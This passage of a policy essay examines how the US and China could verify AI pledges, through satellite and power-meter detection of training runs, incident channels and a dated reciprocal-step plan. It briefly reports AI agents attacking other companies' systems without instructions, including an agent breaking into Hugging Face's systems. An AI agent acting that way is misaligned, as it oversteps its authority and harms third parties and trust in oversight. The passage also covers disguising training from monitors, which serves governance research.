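Even then, the rival would see the attack but not the decision behind it. A missile that selected its own target can leave the same crater as one aimed by an officer. Investigators might learn more from a captured weapon, or from a drone that kept selecting targets after jamming had cut its radio link. But they would need the attacker's records to establish that nobody approved a strike, and the attacker could withhold or falsify them.

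In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments could make military AI easier to recognise by using separate networks, distinct hardware or verifiable digital markers. They cite a Cold War precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s they had put missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while space rockets stayed above ground, so observers could tell the two apart. Similar differences in AI would help a rival count the weapons that use it, but wouldn't show whether a human had approved a particular strike.

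### Tests and safety frameworks

Anyone can check whether a developer has published a safety framework, but the framework may promise very little. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists frameworks without commitments among the signs that competition has lowered safety standards. Outsiders can compare a framework with the models a company later releases, but cannot see whether managers overruled a warning from staff.

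Employees could reveal whether a pledge was kept. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple because they need no new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. An employee who reported a violation to a foreign government would also risk prosecution for espionage.

Foreign experts can partly check a pledge to test models before release by examining the released models. They can download an open-weight model, or question a closed one through its website, and try to get help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. If they succeed easily, the developer either tested badly or ignored the results. If they fail, they learn less, because a model can be safe without anyone having tested it. They also cannot examine a model that a company uses only internally.

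A developer could strengthen its claim by giving a neutral body dated digital fingerprints of the model and the test report before release. If both matched later, outsiders would know that the report predated the release and described the same model, but not whether the tests were thorough. For stronger assurance, inspectors would have to identify and test the model, data and code the developer had used, which are also the files a competitor would most like to steal.

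### Limits on training

A large training run needs a building full of chips, a lot of electricity and cooling equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* shows that commercial satellites can pick out data halls, substations, generators, cooling towers and new construction. The images cannot show the chips. In both of the paper's case studies, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, the images contradicted some of what companies had announced.

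By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a public database from an American research group, covered an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing at 86 sites. The group's researchers know more about American companies than about Chinese ones. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates the computing available to five leading developers, all American, using company disclosures and financial filings where it can. Chinese intelligence agencies can read these estimates, while American agencies would have to do more of the equivalent work on China themselves.

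Smaller sites are harder to find. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that satellites can detect sites down to roughly 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In one set of images, a computer program recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. A site with the equivalent of 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

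By comparison, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the biggest site, Anthropic and Amazon's in New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts. Neither country could easily hide a site that large. But Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if it tried. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

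Electricity supply is another clue, but it produces many false leads. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a global halt, notes that satellites can see the transmission lines feeding large sites. Aluminium smelters need similar lines, so inspectors might have to visit every smelter to check that none had become a data centre.

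Finding a data centre does not reveal what it is being used for. Idle time and maintenance keep the average site's power draw at 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, according to Epoch AI, so a drop in power use could be routine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) warned that power data alone could not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. It also found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

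In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a probe on the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded 930 five-second samples. They distinguished training from other uses of AI, and from computing unrelated to AI, with 97 per cent accuracy. An inspector would need physical access to the chip to repeat this.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tried to do the same with one meter for a whole data centre. During a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, about once a second. Power use rises and falls with this rhythm, while customer requests produce no steady rhythm. The method uses a technique from sonar to follow the rhythm as it drifts. It detected at least 96 per cent of runs in five-minute samples when the operator did not try to hide them,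 with false alarms in 1 per cent of samples without a run. When the operator used the most effective disguise they tested, the method still detected 87 per cent of runs with a day of monitoring, and disguise made training much more expensive.

Kimpson and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data, and other equipment with a similar rhythm can set it off. The meter must also be at the site and outside the operator's control, so the monitored country would have to agree to it. Baker and colleagues warn that states will probably be able to circumvent devices on or near chips until engineers make substantial progress. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that physical inspections can often replace technology that is not yet ready. However, inspections bring back the problem of exposure.

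A meter outside the building is much closer to the missile-factory sensor. It would show when a company was training a model, but not its code or data. In their 2025 chapter, Vaynman and Volpe argue that effective checks on advanced AI models would probably require states to disclose algorithms and training data. That is plausible for a rule about what a model may be able to do, but it looks too pessimistic for one that depends on whether a large training run is under way. Chinese companies might still object to a meter, since its readings could help American officials estimate how many chips the companies have.

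A pause is easier to check if it covers all large training at a site. Beijing could learn little from outside about Anthropic's delay, because the company continued other research and still served customers. A cap on the total computing used for one model would be harder to check, because inspectors would have to add up computing done at different times and places. Either limit would also become harder to enforce as developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first control to fail.

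### Do some pledges need no checking?

A state may keep a pledge simply because breaking it would be foolish, and the best example is human approval of nuclear launch. A leader who let software start a nuclear war would risk destroying his own country through a technical fault, whatever his rival did. Washington can therefore reasonably expect Beijing to keep the Lima commitment in normal times, even without seeing inside a Chinese command centre. It should be less confident if Chinese leaders come to fear an attack that would kill them before they could respond. Soviet leaders built Perimeter because they feared such an attack.

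Self-interest is a weaker guarantee for a pledge on autonomous strikes. Commanders do not want weapons that choose the wrong target, which gives them a reason to keep the pledge in peacetime. It would be harder to keep in a war, when it would matter most, because an enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its operator, and waiting for approval can mean losing a battle.

Testing before release falls in between. A government has good reason to find out whether a domestic company's model could help someone make a biological weapon, since the victims might be its own citizens. The company bears the whole cost of a delay but only part of the harm from an attack, so it may rush the tests unless the government insists on thorough ones.

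The argument fails for a cap on training if either side believes a lead in AI will be decisive. Baker and colleagues add that restraint by one country may do little to reduce some risks. A model that escapes control in China could harm Americans even if every American company had stopped training.

Both states also need to share an interest in keeping the pledge. Giving up biological weapons suited the United States in 1969, but the Soviet Union secretly built more. A government should ask what its rival would gain by cheating, rather than assume that the rival sees the pledge the same way.

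### False alarms

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the watching state can miss cheating but never sees cheating that did not happen. Anyone monitoring AI would make both mistakes. With a 1 per cent error rate for each five-minute sample, a compliant data centre would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues lower the rate to 0.1 per cent by judging a whole day's readings together. Daily checks of 100 compliant sites would still produce about 37 false alarms a year.

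Monitors could dismiss most of these false alarms by waiting. A real training run lasts for weeks and should trigger the alarm repeatedly, while a chance error is unlikely to recur the next day. But a machine with a similar rhythm would keep triggering the alarm, and someone would have to visit the site or accept the operator's explanation.

Governments can also see restraint where there is none. If a Chinese company released fewer models because it had lost access to chips, American officials might think Beijing was holding it back and offer something in return. They would feel cheated when the releases resumed, although Beijing had promised nothing. Chinese analysts could likewise mistake a half-finished American data centre for restraint when its owner was only waiting for an electrical transformer.

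An accident is more dangerous if a rival mistakes it for an attack. OpenAI's agents have already attacked other companies' systems without instructions. If Chinese agents did the same to an American power company, Washington would have to judge within hours whether someone had ordered the attack. If Beijing refused early on to share records, it might look guilty, as Iraq did after its refusals, even if Beijing was only protecting the model.

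Sarah Kreps argues in the 2025 collection that such miscalculation comes mainly from a long period of uncertainty about each side's capabilities, which faster, more open development could shorten. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed is the danger because competitors cut corners on safety. If he is right, a faster race would also produce more accidents for governments to misread.

Asking before reacting would prevent some of these mistakes. A government that suspected a forbidden training run could spend several days questioning its rival through the incident channel, because the run would take much longer to finish. It would have far less time to ask if AI agents were already shutting down its power stations.

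## Which form suits which AI risk?

Specialists who write about the AI Dialogue disagree about how much Washington and Beijing should ask of each other. Some want the two governments to compare methods and then act separately. Others think only a binding halt would help, and still others think the United States should refuse any restraint China could exploit. Much of the disagreement is about whether a country would still want to hold back if its rival did not.

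### Act separately and compare notes

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". He expects self-interest to drive most of the risk reduction. Each government would reduce the dangers of its own country's AI for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did. Talks would help both sides build safer systems and let each learn what the other was doing. He would treat a binding agreement as a bonus.

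Sheehan mainly argues that even leading scientists don't know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful. He therefore cares less about the US and China agreeing on the same rules than about both getting better at building AI safely. He wants them to share ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade its operator's control. Some safety techniques also make a model more capable, but he thinks one that made it 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary.

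Sheehan doesn't expect either side to trust the other's promises. The Americans learn little when a Chinese official says his government takes a risk "very seriously", but if they then discuss the details, they can often tell whether the Chinese have thought hard about the problem. Sheehan opposes trading American chips for Chinese safety measures because he thinks a government that works on safety only as a concession will do it half-heartedly.

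*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes regular meetings, without any negotiation, where technical experts from both governments would discuss cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and AI errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Export controls and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda, and Washington would not press China to restrict its open-weight models. MacCarthy and Schonander cite as an example the 2024 Lima statement, which committed both governments to keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. In their account, officials negotiated when and where to announce the commitment but not whether to keep it, because each government already wanted human control.

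The Lima example also shows the weakness of the approach, since neither government gave anything up there. A government has its own reasons to test models for dangerous abilities, but much less reason to stop training a model that might put it ahead. Sheehan accepts that his approach "might well prove insufficient". But binding limits probably can't be agreed for now, and governments that have learned to test models will be better able to write them later.

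Ruling out all bargaining seems too strict. In 2025 each government suspended export restrictions in response to the other, and each could check the published rules. Sheehan's objection is convincing for work that depends on effort and judgement, such as searching a model for dangerous abilities, but less so for a step that a rival can measure, such as a 30-day delay.

### Start with a few narrow problems

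Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University prefers narrow steps to a sweeping framework and is more concerned with accidents. Xiao argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that AI systems act so quickly that officials will have little time to tell a fault in one from a deliberate attack.

In September, Xiao suggested emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and a joint working group on testing. She also suggested that the two governments identify types of infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities that both consider unacceptable. She noted that an open-source model from the Chinese company Zhipu had helped contain the OpenAI agent that got into Hugging Face's systems. Each country may therefore need the other's help in an emergency.

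A critic could reply that small steps often don't lead to larger ones. The Geneva talks of 2024 never had a second round, and a government can secretly ignore a voluntary list. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that in both countries, expertise in the models and the authority to act often belong to different people. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has more testing expertise than any other American agency but cannot block a release. In China, no agency clearly has the job of evaluating frontier risks. The roadmap argues that without capable agencies, an endorsement by the two leaders "produces a channel rather than a process".

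Narrow steps suit weak institutions. An emergency contact point, for example, needs only one office on each side that answers at any hour and can reach someone with power to act. It also does not require goodwill. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman said that the unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua have run for seven years takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest".

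### Stop together

Researchers at MIRI, an American institute that favours an international halt, think careful work in two separate programmes does not solve the problem if both keep racing. They believe that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably lead to human extinction, whichever country built it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

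The draft treaty by MIRI researchers would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Some permitted runs would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). The researchers would not rely on each country to declare its own chips, because each would assume the other was hiding some.

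Many people inside the AI companies share part of this concern. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate halt. According to the statement's text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

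MIRI's proposal would be difficult to carry out because it requires inspectors inside data centres in two countries that have not yet agreed on what an "incident" is. The researchers acknowledge that the political will does not exist, and propose to begin with confidence-building and transparency measures. They and Sheehan could therefore support many of the same first steps. They disagree about whether those steps must lead to enforceable limits, and probably about how much time governments have to complete them. If dangerous systems are a year or two away, a gradual exchange of testing methods may produce results too late.

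Few advocates of a halt want one country to stop alone. *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which wants a treaty that China also signs. It also quotes a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a pause, who wants enough major powers to "express willingness to halt". A government could do that without a treaty by declaring that it would stop if its rivals stopped under agreed checks. The declaration would require no sacrifice until others accepted, so it would reveal little about the government's intentions. But it would press a rival that had already called for human control of AI to say whether it accepted the same terms.

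### Refuse to be exploited

Dodge and Hochberg think China supports AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat, so they expect a deal to restrain only American companies. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, which other governments knew about and did not punish. Instead of an agreement, they want the United States to deny China advanced chips, cloud computing, software and skilled people. They cite estimates that American and allied control over these inputs could remain effective for five to ten years.

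The difference in enforcement is a serious problem for a binding text, but much less of one for a presidential statement that no American court would enforce, or for a small step that Washington can stop if China does not reciprocate. Denial also does little about accidents, or about Chinese models already available for anyone to download. Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe how restricted chips have leaked through middlemen and how Chinese organisations have sought to use others through cloud services.

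An article in Lawfare challenges the assumption that racing is the safer choice. If the two countries are roughly level, each faces a serious risk of losing. Suppose a government values winning at 100, losing at −200 and a cancelled race at 0. With an even chance of winning, racing is worth (0.5 × 100) − (0.5 × 200) = −50, so the government should prefer to cancel. With an 80 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth 80 − 40 = 40. A government confident of its lead will therefore be much less interested in a halt than one that expects a close race. The calculation assumes that each side could tell whether the other had stopped.

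President Trump opposes global AI rules (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026) and sounds like he expects to win.

### Comparing the forms

These positions are easier to reconcile if governments choose a form for each risk separately. A joint text, parallel statements and reciprocal steps have different strengths:

| | Joint text | Parallel statements | Reciprocal steps |
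|---|---|---|---|
| **Domestic cost** | Highest; each leader must defend words the other side helped to write | Lower; each leader chooses the wording, though critics can still attack the conciliation | Low for a small step, but critics can attack the first mover until the rival answers |
| **Speed** | Usually months or years | Days or weeks once officials agree on the substance | One government can start at once; an answer may take months or never come |
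| **Clarity** | Best, if the text defines its terms | Good only where the key sentences match | The step can be clear, but not what counts as an equal answer |
| **Visibility** | Can give each side a right to check | Only what outsiders can already see | Good if governments choose steps the rival can see |
| **Durability** | Potentially longest, especially with a notice period for withdrawal | Weak; a successor can stop repeating the words | Lasts while both sides find each round worthwhile |
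| **Harm if one side cheats** | Large if the other relies on the text and leaves it slowly | Small for a promise both would keep anyway; larger if one side changes its forces because of it | Limited if the steps are small and reversible |

The choice depends mainly on incentives. If both governments would keep a commitment anyway, parallel statements are enough. If one government's measure works only when it fits the other's, they need a common text, although it can be short and technical. If each would gain by cheating, they need a common text with checks, or steps so small that neither loses much when the other cheats.

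### Human control of weapons

Parallel statements suit human control of nuclear launches. Neither government is likely to let the other inspect its command system, so a joint text would be more formal but give no more evidence of compliance. Trump and Xi could publish the Lima sentence in their own readouts when they meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Repeating it at every summit would partly make up for its weak durability.

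China could go further, without a negotiation, by issuing its own statement to match the 2022 American, British and French pledge, which also covers the software that informs a launch decision. According to aisafetychina, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua has suggested that the United States and China agree on "red lines" and on detailed methods for assessing the risks of AI in nuclear command. This more demanding course would need a shared text, because each country would have to know exactly which uses the other had ruled out.

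Parallel statements also suit autonomous strikes at first, but the wording needs more care. A vague promise would let each side believe that the other had accepted more than it had. The two governments could each publish the same sentence requiring a human to approve any attack on the other country's forces or territory. This would cover less than Bessent's broadest version of the Shenzhen understanding, but it would include the strikes most likely to start a war between them.

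Neither side could easily verify such a promise during a war, so neither should base its defences on the other's compliance. Each could make the promise more credible in peacetime by publishing its rules for approving these weapons. The Pentagon already does so, and China could usefully reply by publishing its own. A joint text would be harder to write because the two militaries define autonomous weapons very differently.

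### Why a warning needs a shared procedure

A warning works only if someone on the other side receives, understands and believes it. When Washington and Moscow created their hotline in 1963, they had to agree on a cable route, compatible teleprinters and encoding equipment. A channel for AI warnings needs less hardware, but officials still have to agree on who answers, how to confirm a message is real, which events they must report and how quickly.

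Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said in a report carried by ThePrint that both governments want to be able to manage a crisis that crosses borders. Agreed procedures make it easier to tell an accident from an attack, because each side can learn from the other's silence as well as from its messages.

Suppose AI agents from China disrupt an American power company, and Washington thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. The two governments have agreed to report such accidents within two hours. Washington expects Beijing to send a report after 90 per cent of accidents, and to send a false one as cover after 20 per cent of attacks. If a report arrives, the probability of an accident rises to

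(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

If no report arrives, it falls to 0.05 / 0.45, or about 0.11.

Without an agreed definition or deadline, Chinese officials might spend hours debating whether the event counts, and report only 30 per cent of accidents in time. Washington would then learn very little from either a report, which raises the probability of an accident only to 0.60, or silence, which lowers it only to about 0.47.

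The numbers also suggest that once both sides expect a report, an official who misses the deadline after a real accident makes his country look guilty. The procedure should therefore let a government send a brief notice before it knows the cause, and officials should practise using it. The joint or parallel scenario exercises Xiao proposes would help, since the two sides could discover any differences in how they understand "incident" before a real one occurs.

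A short working-level protocol would be enough to set up a channel between the two governments. It would not restrict any company, so leaders would find it easier to defend than a limit on AI development. Either government could start alone by naming a contact and inviting test calls, but the channel would not work until the other side had decided who would answer and what a message means.

### Tests can differ, but training limits must match

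A country gains from testing its own models whatever its rival does, because developers can fix the faults they find before release. The United States and China therefore do not need the same test questions, deadlines or pass marks, and different tests may find different faults.

The June 2026 American executive order is a starting point. It encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing the most capable models, mainly to assess their ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to the Asia Society. The scheme is voluntary and its benchmark is classified, so Beijing cannot see how demanding it is. Officials also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June to pause publication of its evaluation reports. Washington could give China more evidence of American testing by resuming publication, with sensitive details removed.

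In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes a stricter national rule. Auditors would test every model for dangers involving cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Cloud providers and sites such as Hugging Face would have to check that a foreign open model had passed before distributing it. China could create a similar system or rely on the American one.

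The rule would cover Chinese models without Beijing's signature, but only on services that obey American law. A user could still download an untested model from a Chinese site. Beijing might also see the certificate as a trade barrier, especially since some Chinese scholars object to standards set by Washington alone. The two governments could start testing without a common text, but they would need one to accept each other's certificates.

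Limits on training are hard to adopt unilaterally. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that American laboratories and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would let China take the lead in AI. It also reported that about 40 per cent of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI, so a president who slowed the industry could hurt millions of investors. An account from Fudan University describes a proposal for frontier laboratories in several countries to pause at the same time, under effective verification, because a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind.

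Such a limit needs one definition for both countries. If Washington counted only the first stage of training while Beijing counted every stage, each could accuse the other of exceeding the same number. The limit would also need regular revision. MIRI's researchers cite evidence that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years a run of about 1.1 × 10²³ operations could produce a model as capable as one that now takes 10²⁴, so a limit fixed at 10²⁴ would allow far more capable models. Their proposed treaty would therefore also restrict some research, but those restrictions would be even harder to verify than limits on training.

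Parallel statements about training limits would be weak, and a joint text strong enough to work seems unlikely soon. In the meantime, governments could agree on how to measure computing power, practise monitoring at a few sites and state the conditions under which they would accept a halt. Not every country would need to join at the start. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could detect and deter development elsewhere.

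### One exchange in dated steps

The following sequence, which neither government has proposed, illustrates how Osgood's method might work for AI. It begins with software flaws because Chinese officials worry that American AI could find weaknesses in their infrastructure, and giving China access to the most capable American models is, in Paul Triolo's phrase, "politically radioactive".

| Date | What the United States does | What China can check |
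|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2026 | Trump tells Xi privately in Miami what he is about to announce | Whether the announcement matches |
| January 11, 2027 | The White House announces that from February to July it will report at least five serious flaws a month, found with AI, in Chinese-made hospital and water equipment. It invites China to take a step of its own choosing | The number and the dates |
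| February 1 | Officials send the first five reports, and send five more at the start of each month whatever China does | Chinese engineers can reproduce each flaw |
| April 30 | Officials judge whether China has given an acceptable answer | American officials can explain their judgement privately |
| June 1 | If it has, Washington starts giving 14 days' notice before an American company releases a model that is unusually good at cyberattacks, with advice for defenders | Whether each notice came before the release |
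| July 1 | Officials send the last reports. Without an acceptable answer, the programme ends here | Whether the reports stop |

To be acceptable, China's response would have to be visible to Washington and require some sacrifice. China might report similar flaws in American equipment, or hold back a powerful open-weight model for a month while testers examined it. Another speech about human control would not be enough. As Osgood advised, Washington would not publicly demand a particular response, but diplomats could discuss examples in private.

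The opening step would not limit American companies, and Washington could end it at any time, though it could not take back reports it had already sent. Each report would also be some evidence that Washington was not planning to attack the Chinese system concerned, because it would give up a possible way in.

The reports alone would probably not change Beijing's mind. Suppose Beijing puts the chance that Washington is trustworthy at 0.3, and thinks a trustworthy government would complete the six months of reports with probability 0.8 and a hostile one with probability 0.4. If Washington completes them, Beijing's estimate rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.28), or about 0.46. If a trustworthy government would then take the June step with probability 0.8 and a hostile one with probability only 0.2, taking that step would raise the estimate to about 0.77. The second step therefore has to be more demanding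 than the first.

Washington might also have to suspend the programme early. If it had evidence that Chinese agencies were using a reported flaw to attack hospitals elsewhere, it should ask for an explanation before the next batch of reports was due. It should not say in advance how many violations it would tolerate.

The plan could fail at the start if Chinese officials saw the announcement as a boast about how easily Americans could hack their hospitals. American intelligence agencies could undermine the plan by handing over only trivial flaws. China also requires companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days, so its security services could learn of a flaw and use it abroad before anyone repaired it. Washington could reduce that risk by choosing equipment that few other countries use and by warning foreign customers at the same time.

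A Chinese response might be hard to recognise. MacCarthy wrote in July that China was already moving towards keeping its most capable models closed, so if a company held one back, Beijing would have to explain why for the delay to count as a response.

China could instead move first by announcing that for six months no Chinese company would release the weights of a model with strong cyberattack abilities until testers had examined it for 30 days. That would address a danger the House committee chairs described, and Washington could respond by reporting flaws. But Chinese companies would win foreign users more slowly, and critics at home could accuse Xi of giving in to American pressure.

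Politics is the most likely cause of failure in either version. A large arms sale to Taiwan or another chip restriction in the spring could persuade Beijing that the gesture was a trick. In Washington, members of Congress could criticize the president for repairing Chinese equipment while Chinese hackers attacked American companies. The June step would also need the cooperation of AI companies, which take part in pre-release testing voluntarily and may not want Beijing to know their release dates.
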